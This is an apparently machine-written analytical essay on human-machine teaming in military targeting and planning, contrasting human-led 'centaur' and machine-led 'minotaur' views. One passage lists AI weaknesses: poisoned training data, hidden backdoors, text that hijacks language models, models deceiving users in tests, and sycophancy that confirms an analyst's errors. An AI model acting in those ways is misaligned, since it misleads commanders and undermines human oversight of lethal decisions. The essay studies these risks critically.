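# Close human-machine teaming in military decision-making: why it arises and what it does

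## What close human-machine teaming means in military decisions

In close human-machine teaming, people and software make a decision together, and each affects the other's contribution before the decision is final. In armed forces, the decision is usually about what to attack, when and with which weapon, or which plan to follow. For example, a program might search drone video for enemy vehicles and rank what it finds. An officer then removes some entries from the list and asks for a closer look at others, and the program updates the ranking.

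Most of the software in such teams is a decision-support system, which gathers data, detects objects, ranks targets or proposes plans for a person who formally makes the decision. Ukraine's Delta is a well-known example. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and later applications added live video with AI analysis and software that keeps drones out of each other's way.

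Definitions of "teaming" differ in scope. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process with a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. It reserves the word for complex tasks in physical space and calls joint mental work, especially decision-making, "collaboration". *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) favours one term for everything, including work with software that has no physical form, since most interactions between people and AI are of that kind. The wider usage is more convenient for military decisions, but the feedback loop in the narrower definition is worth keeping because it distinguishes close teaming from three things that resemble it.

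An artillery gun is a plain tool. Its crew knows what it can do and can predict the result, and, as Kaushal and colleagues point out, the gun generates no information or behaviour of its own for the crew to account for. A map display is a tool in the same sense, and Delta was roughly that in 2016. But a product can stop being a plain tool without changing its name, as Delta did once a program was picking objects out of the video and officers had to weigh its classifications as well as read the picture.

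Remote control is different again, because all the teamwork is among humans. A small drone, flown by a pilot who sees through its camera, sends back pictures and carries out commands. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single strike by such a drone: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who makes the decision.

At the far end, weapons select and attack targets alone, and people contribute nothing after designing and launching them. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and homes in on radar emitters, arguably qualifies, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 legal and policy analysis in Just Security. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, reportedly does too. It is hard to establish how many such weapons exist, since CSIS, in a single paper, calls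 the V2U fully autonomous but denies that anyone has fielded end-to-end autonomy.

By the feedback test, a lot of software that suppliers describe as a teammate is still a tool. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 recent works on AI decision support and found that the systems were largely passive, displaying an answer and an explanation with no further exchange. In one case, a program for finding themes in large collections of text reduced users' mental work, but they still regarded it as a tool because the interaction was one-way. The studies show that giving a person a program to work with is not enough to make the two a team. They don't establish how common the problem is in a headquarters, because they are civilian, many of them medical, and most lasted a single session.

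### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms, which describe when a system may act. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves, and *on the loop* when it acts unless a supervising person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in the US rules on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised ones have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones have a human out of the loop.

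A person "in the loop" may have less control over a weapon than the phrase suggests. A missile that guides itself after launch still counts, because a person picked the target. A person may also approve a group of targets at once, and an example in Just Security shows how that can go wrong. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the approval still covers each tank the swarm can find. It sets a general standard that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and US officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible.

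The directive leaves a larger gap for teaming because it covers only weapons. A program that ranks targets for an officer therefore falls outside it, however strongly the ranking influences the officer. CSIS argues that software able to select targets and direct force should count as a weapon system in its own right. It made this argument after a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

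### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a finer scale, from engineering psychology, with ten levels. It adapts a list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea vehicles. The right-hand column below applies the definition of close teaming to each level.

| Level | What the computer does | Close teaming? |
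|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | No |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Weakly |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Possible |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Possible |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Possible; human in the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Possible if the veto is usable; human on the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No |
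| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | No |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | No |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No |

Close teaming therefore falls between levels 2 and 6, though the upper limit is not sharp. A system that gives an operator two seconds to veto an action, while nine other alerts are on the screen, is effectively at level 7.

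Falling within that band is not enough for close teaming. The scale describes who holds authority, but close teaming also requires a way for the person's input to reach the program. If a level 4 system recommends one target and cannot register the officer's objection, the officer can still refuse, but the next recommendation will be unaffected.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A targeting system might collect and sort images at level 7 or higher but select targets at level 4. An official who describes the whole system as "level 4" leaves out the fact that software determined which images anyone would see. Parasuraman and colleagues think the choice of level matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human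 activity".

### One target through the cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding a possible target, checking it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. In the invented case below, a brigade expects an attack, and its commander wants to destroy the enemy's truck-mounted rocket launchers first.

*Finding.* A targeting officer enters that priority and draws a search area on the map. The software searches drone video, satellite images and radar returns, marks forty vehicles as possible launchers, and gives each a score. An analyst starts at the top of the list, so the ranking affects which vehicles a person reviews, and the vehicle ranked 31st will probably not be reviewed. Three of the top five are grain trucks. The analyst labels them, the software lowers the score of everything with the same outline, and a truck beside a barn moves from sixth place to first.

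The analyst wants to check from another angle. The software proposes diverting a drone from a nearby road, which would leave the road unwatched for ten minutes, and the analyst agrees. The new pictures show launch tubes under netting and washing on a line behind the barn, which the software's database lists as disused. The analyst corrects the entry. The software recalculates the likely harm to civilians and removes the heaviest rocket from its weapon options.

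*Approving.* Next the software offers three courses of action, which are military plan options that state which forces do what, when and by which route. For one truck, each option specifies a weapon, a time and a flight path. The options are artillery now, an attack drone in twelve minutes, or a drone strike on the road after the truck has left the farm. The commander consults a legal adviser, rules out artillery because of the family, and asks about the road. From earlier launcher movements, the software estimates that the truck will leave within the hour and spend about four minutes on open ground. Four minutes is too short for a new discussion, so the commander has to approve any strike there in advance, before anyone has seen the scene. The commander approves the strike on condition that no other vehicle is within 200 metres.

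*Striking.* The truck pulls out. The software follows it and steers the attack drone into position, then a second truck pulls up close behind it. Because of the condition the commander set, the software withholds the prompt to attack. The drone operator recognises the second truck as a military escort and asks the commander to lift the condition, which takes ninety seconds of the four minutes. With a human in the loop, the drone now waits for the operator to confirm, whereas with a human on the loop it would dive unless the operator pressed stop.

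To assess the strike, the software compares before-and-after images and rates the launcher as destroyed. The analyst notices that no rocket fuel burned, suspects a decoy, and marks the result as unconfirmed. The truck's type goes back on the search list with a lower score for that outline. The next day's ranking is different, and the analyst reads it with more suspicion.

On the same morning, an analyst could instead accept the list as it stands and a commander could approve the top option. Every formal step would still take place, with a human in the loop throughout, but neither of them would consider the family behind the barn.

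### Three settings

Close teaming occurs in three settings that differ mainly in how much time people have and what they are able to check.

Staff planning is the slowest. Officers compare courses of action over hours or days, so they have time to look things up. Nurkin and Siegel describe war games at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting in which planners used large language models, programs that generate text, to connect layers of information, from a region's economic ties down to the dynamics of a single country, and then refined their courses of action with the results. These models are known to invent facts, but a staff with hours to check has a fair chance of finding the errors. A bias running through the whole plan is harder to spot. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, suggests that software gives more weight to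 what can be counted, so teams may drift toward wars of attrition, where losses are easy to tally, and away from attempts to surprise and unnerve an enemy commander. Layton cites Ukraine's turn to positional fighting in 2023, as Delta spread, as a possible example but concedes that nobody can prove it. Minefields and a shortage of shells would on their own explain much of that stalemate.

Target selection takes minutes or hours and repeats many times a day. Each decision is small compared with a campaign plan, but the volume strains the people making them. Nurkin and Siegel's main example of teaming without a physical machine is the US military's Project Maven, which detects and tags objects or people of interest in imagery and other intelligence so that analysts can choose where to look. US forces now use a descendant of it, the Maven Smart System, for intelligence and targeting.

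Crews working with uncrewed vehicles may have only seconds to make a decision. In the "loyal wingman" concept, a pilot directs a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The pilot is also flying a fighter and cannot review each of the software's choices, so the pilot contributes mostly early on, by setting tasks and limits, but still makes some decisions later. Kaushal and colleagues give a similar example, in which operators send a drone into defended airspace under set rules of engagement, and the drone's own classification of targets then changes what the operators do next. Because of this time pressure, a trial in which staff officers had an hour to question a plan is weak evidence about how a pilot would decide in five seconds.

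### Necessity, preference and the disputes

A force may adopt close teaming in a given system out of operational necessity, design preference, or both. Teaming is an operational necessity when the demands of the fight mean the task would fail without it. It is a design preference when commanders, lawmakers, engineers or suppliers choose it even though another arrangement would also have worked. Delta may be a case of necessity, since Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, a force that CSIS judges impossible to manage without common software. But this is stronger evidence that Ukraine needs the software than that it needs people working beside it. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, suggests a design preference. It can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet the company's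 chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security treats this as a choice about how to use the drone, but notes that such choices often follow from real technical weaknesses, including the risks of hacking and unintended attacks.

There are three competing views about who leads these teams. Some people think humans should set the goals and direct the machines, an arrangement they call a centaur. Others expect software to end up directing what people do, which is called a minotaur. A third group doubts that the human role is real, because a person who approves advice without being able to understand or affect it lacks what lawyers and diplomats call meaningful human control. These disagreements are partly about facts. They depend on whether combat forces close teaming on armies or institutions choose it, whether teams decide and adapt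 better than people or machines do alone, and whether people catch a machine's errors or show automation bias by following them. Recent wars provide some of the evidence. They have also sharpened a dispute that facts alone will not settle, about who is responsible for the harm when a machine shaped the decision.

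## The view that people should lead the team

The best-known case for human-led teams comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons (Sauer, 2021, *What degree of human involvement should there be*). In spring 2016 he published "Centaur Warfighting: The False Choice of Humans vs. Automation" in the Temple International & Comparative Law Journal. The centaur of Greek myth has a human head and torso on a horse's body, and in Scharre's picture the person supplies judgement while the machine supplies speed and precision. In a 2015 press note, *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, he had already applied the centaur label to plans the Pentagon had just announced. He gave the reasoning behind it in a February 2016 CNAS report,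 *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines are faster, more precise and more reliable than people at many military tasks, as long as conditions stay within what their designers planned for.
2. People cope better when conditions change or the situation is ambiguous, and they can make moral judgements and answer for them.
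3. One system can use both sets of strengths without losing either.
4. A team led by people will therefore do better than people alone or machines alone.

Scharre's evidence for the machines includes guided weapons, whose precision has sharply reduced civilian casualties. His main example of human flexibility is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. As Scharre later told the story on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Petrov knew that the system was new and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing, so Petrov reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight glinting off clouds. Scharre says an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do. To support combining people and machines, Scharre pointed to chess, where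 mixed teams at the time beat the best programs, though they no longer do.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Complementary strengths are a reason to have a team, but they don't determine who should lead it. A program could lead and call on a person whenever it met something unfamiliar. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) offers a more direct reason for putting the person in charge. Ryseff, an analyst at the research institute RAND, argues that an algorithm can learn the best way to reach an objective, but only people understand which objectives matter and why. Scharre reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people do when they use a weapon.

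### What the person is for

Scharre separates three roles a person can have in using a weapon. The *essential operator* does something the weapon needs to work properly, such as steering it. The *moral agent* judges whether force is appropriate, for instance whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. The *fail-safe* steps in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

One crew did all three at once during the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. Two American F-15E fighters had orders to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia, and one of them launched a bomb that a crew member steers remotely using a camera in its nose. The crew aimed at coordinates from headquarters and at first could not see the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the bomb into an empty field several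 hundred metres away. The recording later showed the outline of an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could identify as a radar.

Scharre thinks armed forces can often do without a human as the essential operator and may benefit from doing so. A satellite-guided bomb needs no one to steer it, and software may hit a target more accurately than a person would. Airliners already work roughly this way, since automation does most of the flying and pilots are there largely to intervene.

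Removing the moral agent is different. A bomb that flew itself to the wrong coordinates over Serbia would have hit them exactly, but nobody would have asked whether destroying a radar was worth hitting a church, or taken responsibility for the answer.

The harm from removing the human fail-safe depends on how long a fault can continue. Scharre calls the harm a system can do before a person corrects it its "damage potential". A human in the loop can stop a faulty weapon before its next attack. A human on the loop may not understand what is happening until after several attacks, and with nobody watching, the weapon could continue until it runs out of ammunition. An error rate that looks safe in tests can still be dangerous in a large air campaign, which can bring friendly aircraft near missile batteries millions of times. At one error in 10,000 encounters, two million encounters would mean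 200 attacks on friendly aircraft.

The jobs may be harder to separate than this scheme assumes. The F-15E crew noticed the steeple because they were steering the bomb and had to watch the picture. If the bomb had steered itself, they might have been looking at something else. Scharre concedes in a footnote that the pressures that lead armed forces to automate the steering could also make the other two jobs harder.

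### The C-RAM gun

Scharre's model for a good division of labour is C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), an almost entirely automatic system that shoots down incoming fire over American bases. Its radars detect and track each incoming round. Because friendly aircraft often fly over the same bases, its software also marks out a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each aircraft. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the attack. The system aims and fires. Scharre writes that, in theory, the system could do the whole job safely and lawfully by itself.

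The button is for cases that theory doesn't cover. The automatic sector follows aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator can react to something the designers never expected. If the software failed to protect one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and operators missed one in ten of those failures, together they would fail to protect one in 100,000. The operator also separates each engagement from the next, so a single fault doesn't cause a string of wrong shots. Scharre compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling stock market.

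That multiplication only works if the two checks fail independently, and they may not. An operator who sees only what the software displays and has learned to trust it will tend to miss the same aircraft the software misses. Something like this happened in 2003, when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq with people in the loop. Engineers designed C-RAM after those incidents. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in the Patriot's automation. His whole case for human-led teams depends on training that forces operators to exercise judgement, because without it the human is in the loop "in name only".

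C-RAM is good evidence for the value of a fail-safe but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. Deciding to destroy a mortar shell in mid-air takes very little moral judgement. C-RAM is also only a weak example of teaming by the feedback test, since the operator's yes or no does not change what the software proposes next. Someone choosing which building to bomb has to do much more than a C-RAM operator, and we can't tell from the gun's record whether people would do it well at the same pace.

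Scharre also accepts that a human in the loop is sometimes impossible. At least 30 countries have air defences that can switch to a human on the loop, because a mass of incoming missiles could overwhelm anyone approving shots one by one. Scharre finds the risk tolerable partly because these systems defend occupied ships, bases and vehicles, where people can physically switch them off.

Jamming raises a harder problem because a drone that loses contact with its controller needs a rule to follow. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that a person approved earlier. A "fail-dangerous" rule also lets it use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" rule lets it look for new targets. Scharre doubts that offensive missions need a fail-deadly rule. Short-range radio links are hard to jam, so a person in a nearby vehicle could often still approve each target.

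### How armed forces took up the idea

In November 2015 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, made "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming" a centrepiece of the third offset strategy, the Pentagon's plan to keep its military lead through new technology. The trade news site Breaking Defense (2015) pointed out that Work had previously run CNAS and helped start the research programme that Scharre headed there. The same small group developed the idea and put it into policy, so the Pentagon's early enthusiasm provides little independent support for it.

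The view has since spread well beyond that group. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer's article for a Marine Corps journal, finds that most plans for future autonomous weapons involve human-machine teams. *Strategic Centaurs*, from West Point's Modern War Institute, extends Scharre's model from firing weapons to the work of staffs who write strategic plans. The US Army's personnel directorate also wants leaders who excel at "integrated human-machine teaming", according to a research question it published in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*. But in the same question, the directorate treats the widespread use of artificial general intelligence, software that can match people across most kinds of mental work, as a "strategic certainty". If that is right, the Army can no longer assume that people understand context better than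 machines, which was half the reason for the team.

Britain declared human-machine teaming its policy for military AI in 2018. In a report for SCSP (2024), an American think tank, Kaushal and colleagues explain that teaming appeals to Britain and the United States because rivals may soon match Western weapons in quality and can build more of them closer to the likely battlefields. A more cautious contribution to *Organisational design*, from the British Army's research journal Ares & Athena, treats teaming as a "socio-technical system", in which people and organisation matter as much as equipment, and warns against the "siren call of automation".

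Most of these documents promise a team without saying who will lead it. US policy requires less human control than officers' speeches suggest. Alexander reads the Pentagon's directive as keeping people in or on the loop for now, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that "in the loop" is a common belief among senior officers and not official policy. Scharre's reading fits the text better, since the directive asks only for "appropriate" human judgement. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group ARI, urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, at a time when the Secretary of War is calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed". *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, instead proposes moving people out of the decision cycle and into a supervisory position above it. People lead under both proposals,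 but a commander would make far fewer decisions under the second.

### The strengths are not fixed

The main objection to Scharre's argument is that the division of strengths between people and machines keeps changing. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that nobody can know what autonomous weapons will be able to do next year, let alone in ten or twenty years. Heller distrusts the optimism of companies that stand to profit, but finds "stubborn techno-pessimism" no easier to defend.

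Scharre saw the problem early. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he expected machines to stay limited "barring major advances in novel computing methods", such as neural networks. Those advances came, and in his 2017 *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, he said that constant change in the technology was a major obstacle to judging autonomous weapons.

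Of the machine weaknesses described in 2016, the one that least applies today is the inability to step outside instructions and consider the wider situation. A Patriot battery could not detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, but a current language model, given what Petrov knew, can reason about whether an attack with only five missiles makes sense. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that such systems might judge as well as Petrov did, Scharre answered "They might, maybe", and asked how reliably they would do so.

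Newer machines are still brittle, meaning that they tend to fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. The machines Scharre described in 2016 failed when events went beyond their programmed rules, while newer ones often fail when events go beyond their training data. There is no training data for a surprise nuclear attack, which also makes testing difficult. Engineers can check an image classifier against pictures of known objects, but they have no comparable way to test how well a program predicts such an attack. ARI adds that brittleness is most dangerous in the same conditions that make autonomy attractive, such as when the enemy has cut communications.

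Manipulation by an enemy has become a bigger problem. In 2016 Scharre worried about malware and about opponents learning to trick a weapon. Scharre's list in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) adds poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and malicious text that takes over a language model. The new list also includes weaknesses that don't depend on an enemy. Language models invent facts, some have deceived users in tests, and they are prone to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is particularly bad for a human-led team because the machine is supposed to catch what the person misses. A program that agrees with an analyst's mistake only makes the analyst more confident.

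Scharre's later defence relies less on the limits of machines and more on the kind of question they face. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre imagines a drone watching someone in a dark alley. Software could probably become better than people at telling whether the person is holding a rifle or a rake. It is much harder to tell whether the person is an enemy fighter, because civilians in the area may carry rifles against bandits, and someone holding a shovel may have just buried a bomb. The distinction is sensible but one of degree, since Scharre allows that a reasoning system with access to all the reports might also reach a judgement, while advising caution about using one.

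Ryseff answers that developers can choose what the machine is good at. The easiest bomb detector to build recognises badly hidden roadside bombs, which soldiers spot anyway. A detector that finds far fewer bombs, but only ones soldiers would miss, is more useful to the team. This is a good reply for any task where people still catch things that software doesn't, and it gives developers something to measure. But Ryseff admits that badly designed teams do worse than AI alone. Ryseff also claims, with little evidence, that algorithms will "never" understand which adversaries a country should defeat. Heller objects to this sort of fixed pessimism.

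One argument for human leadership does not depend on the limits of current software. In a discussion with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, published as U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), Scharre asked whether some tasks should stay with people even if machines could do them. If so, people should lead because someone has to make the moral choice and answer for it. Unlike the 2016 argument, this one does not imply that the human-led team will win, and an army that accepts it may have to give up some effectiveness.

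Speed may limit how far people can lead. In March 2026 Scharre wrote for CNAS that people "will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing" as machines take over more of the work, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, and will have to trust it. In the 80,000 Hours interview Scharre compared the commander of a future large-scale drone war to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the instructions but cannot intervene in real time. Such a commander would still set the goals but, unlike a C-RAM operator, could not stop a particular shot.

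## The view that machines will come to lead the team

Scharre casts the human as a coach on the sidelines. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), a reply to Scharre in the US Army War College's journal, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect many future teams to have a program as the coach and people on the field. The Minotaur of Greek myth has a bull's head on a man's body, so in their metaphor the inhuman part does the thinking.

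### Why software would take the lead

The argument starts from the fact that AI programs got good at chess and mathematics but struggled for decades with seeing, walking and picking things up, which small children can do. Early researchers had expected chess and mathematics to be the hard problems, because people find them hard. As a result, organisations often automate scheduling before manual work. In an April 2023 interview, Sparrow and Henschke gave the example of office cleaning, where software can assign the cleaners but a person still has to empty the bins.

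They expect the same pattern in armies, with machines replacing people first in roles that direct others and last in roles that involve handling objects or crossing rough ground. They think drones have obscured this because the air has few obstacles and a drone rarely has to pick anything up. On land, somebody has to haul ammunition through mud, dig defences and clear buildings. Ships need people to load the weapons and service the engines, but software could plan routes, run the air defences and rank targets.

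Scharre objects that software misses the context that makes a target lawful. Sparrow and Henschke reply that context sometimes makes the judgement easy, because in a particular battle every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target. Their reply is convincing for a submarine in the open ocean, but it hardly addresses Scharre's case of someone holding a rifle in an alley.

Sparrow and Henschke next draw on Thomas Adams, who argued in the same journal in 2001 that faster combat would leave people too little time to decide, so armies would have to hand many decisions to computers. If machine-led teams win more battles as a result, rivals will copy them, which could start an arms race even if nobody particularly wants one.

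A program can come to command soldiers without an army announcing that it is in charge. The US Army was developing a headset that would show soldiers tactical data over their view of the scene, and it had asked industry about adding software to detect targets, predict events and help plan missions. Suppose the headset marks someone as a threat. The soldier knows that it is usually right and that it draws on drones and sensors the soldier can't see. Overruling it means risking the lives of the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke argue that, over time, such advice acquires the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

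The arrangement is more developed in their civilian examples. Workers in Amazon's warehouses follow instructions on handheld devices about what to collect and where to find it. The software assigns goods to wherever collection will be quickest, so workers could not find anything without it. Truck drivers follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors report their speed and may trigger automatic penalties. The closest military equivalent is a gun crew that tows, positions and loads a weapon while software picks the targets and perhaps aims and fires.

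The warehouse and the gun crew barely count as close teaming under the feedback test, since the people carry out instructions and have little effect on the next instruction. The headset is a better example because the soldier can still question a warning. It is also the least certain of the three, since it depends on a guess about how soldiers will behave.

### Teams that may already be machine-led

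Sparrow and Henschke suspect that machines already lead some teams that have a human in the loop. Their examples are Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, and C-RAM, which Scharre had offered as a model of human leadership. They say the software leads if the operator is unlikely ever to contradict it.

A low rate of overruling doesn't by itself show that the machine leads the team. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every thousand alerts. A perfect supervisor would reject one alert in a thousand and a supervisor who approved everything would reject none, so their records would be almost identical. The only way to tell them apart is to check whether they reject the mistaken alerts.

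*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) offers a more useful sign of machine leadership, which is whether the software sets the logic that people then work within. In one of its examples, a hospital program determines the default order in which patients get attention, and clinicians have limited power to change it. Managers may believe oversight is strong because the override exists. A ranked target list can have the same effect, even if the analyst rejects many of the top entries.

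People may also defer to software that performs badly. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a war game at the Army War College in July 2025. One team used a planning tool built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already dated. The tool's plan ignored limits on resources, which the players realised after half an hour. One of them still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and it consists of one remark in one game. But it raises doubt about Sparrow and Henschke's more optimistic claims, because they expected machines to take over by performing better.

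Other evidence suggests that officers do not defer blindly to AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. But survey answers are a poor guide to what these officers would do when a plan is failing. Samotin (2026), who tested 236 West Point cadets for over-trust, describes the evidence on how militaries actually use AI as limited.

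### The premises in 2026

The claim about thinking tasks looks stronger than it did in 2023. For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), faculty gave four commercial language models the college's oral examination for senior officers in February and March 2026. The examiners asked official questions and then improvised follow-ups, as they would with a student. All four models passed without having seen the course materials, with average grades from B+ to A. Six of the eight examiners rated them average or better compared with graduating students.

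The trial was small, and the examiners knew they were grading machines. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current, and Gemini's answers got worse during each session. Boyce and colleagues also say the exam measures strategic knowledge and does not reproduce the judgement command requires.

Wilcox and Metcalf go further and argue that language models are incapable, by design, of reasoning about situations without precedent. They cite an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which the GPT-4o tool never raised the question of Taiwan. The students, who were officers, didn't raise it either until the facilitator pointed out the omission. This is weak evidence of a permanent limit on machines, because it involves only one old model and the officers missed the same question.

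The claim about robots has held up less well. Sparrow and Henschke expected people to keep the sort of work that involves hauling supplies across broken ground under fire. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. Its *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports that the defence ministry's total for supply and evacuation missions in 2026 has since passed 203,000.

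But people seem to do most of the driving. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a mission that the maker presents as a world first, which suggests that the other robots do not steer themselves. Another robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, but troops had scanned the route beforehand and a crew watched for mines and Russian drones, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. Most of these machines are therefore closer to centaurs, with a human head and a mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke were right that moving through a cluttered world is difficult for machines, but they did not anticipate how much a person could help remotely over a radio link.

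Robots have also started to fight. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian lines without any soldiers in the autumn of 2026, and that Russian drones defeated them. If robots keep improving, the machine-led team may be temporary. Sparrow and Henschke suggest better robots as a remedy for anyone who dislikes people serving as the machine's body. They also warn that software able to handle the physical world would probably be better at command too, in which case people could lose both roles.

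The argument from speed also supports this view. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that any armed force that keeps people in the loop, or even on it, "will lose". The prediction assumes artificial general intelligence, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest. Even if Lacey is right, speed is an odd reason to put people under a machine's direction, because a crew takes just as long to load a shell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Where seconds decide the outcome, as in missile defence, an army has a reason to remove people altogether. Machine-led teams make more sense in slower work, such as artillery and supply, where software can plan quickly but people still have to do the physical work.

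### A mix by level of command

Some writers expect both human-led and machine-led teams. Three Army War College teachers, in an article on strategic centaurs for West Point's Modern War Institute, accept that machine-led teams may be appropriate at the tactical level, where units fight, and at the operational level, where headquarters plan campaigns. They point out that even in centaur chess, the human adds nothing when players have less than a minute per move. They want people in charge at the strategic level, where leaders decide what a war is for, because data cannot fully capture the moral questions.

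Two of the three were more cautious in a later article for the Modern War Institute. They warn of "minotaur drift", in which a staff gradually hands its authority to a program that humans were supposed to oversee. They argue that commanders should let machines lead at the lower levels only by deliberate decision. They see the greatest risk in division and corps headquarters, which run large formations and have to plan ahead while responding to the fighting. A division operations officer told one of them that a short-handed staff finds it "easier to edit than create".

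Dividing the work by level is a sensible starting point, but the levels overlap. According to the same article, what a small unit does can now change a whole strategy. If so, leaving tactical choices to software also leaves it some strategic ones. It is also not obvious that machines will stay at the tactical level. In a later podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke discuss where to stop handing decisions to machines. Henschke expects AI to make more of the strategic decisions than of the decisions to kill a particular person. Sparrow does not dispute that forecast, but he thinks an instruction like "Win this war" is the wrong level of decision to hand over.

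### Scharre's answers

In a debate with Sparrow on a U.S. Army War College podcast in June 2023, Scharre conceded that the minotaur was a compelling image and even added to the case for it. He noted that in chess and computer war games, AI plays with the same pieces as its human opponents, so its advantage must come from better command.

Scharre disagreed that the outcome is inevitable. He took the very different uses of facial recognition in China and the United States as evidence that societies choose how to use a technology. He also thought armed forces adopt new technology slowly, especially when it threatens their identity, as steam engines once did for sailors who worked the rigging. One US defence secretary had called AI the top priority while it received about 1 percent of the budget. Officers might also refuse to follow a plan that seemed "spooky and weird" at first and whose value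 became clear only later.

Sparrow replied that an enemy's success would make such reluctance hard to sustain, and that troops would quickly adopt anything that kept them alive, such as threat warnings. But he also supplied some evidence for Scharre's side, since few of the autonomy enthusiasts he asked said they would build the next submarine with no room for a crew. Scharre's point about slowness is less convincing now that the Pentagon's leadership is in a hurry, but his point about choice holds up better because those leaders are still making choices.

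Scharre described a third arrangement, taken from the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Now that people add nothing to a chess program's moves, Kasparov suggests they act as shepherds who pick the right program for each job. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes a similar proposal, in which people are "handlers" who steer a partly independent system toward good results without controlling it moment by moment. The paper criticises the centaur metaphor for implying that person and machine fuse into one body. A handler has more say than a warehouse worker with a handheld device, but much less than the F-15E crew that steered its bomb away from the church.

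### The ethics of taking orders from software

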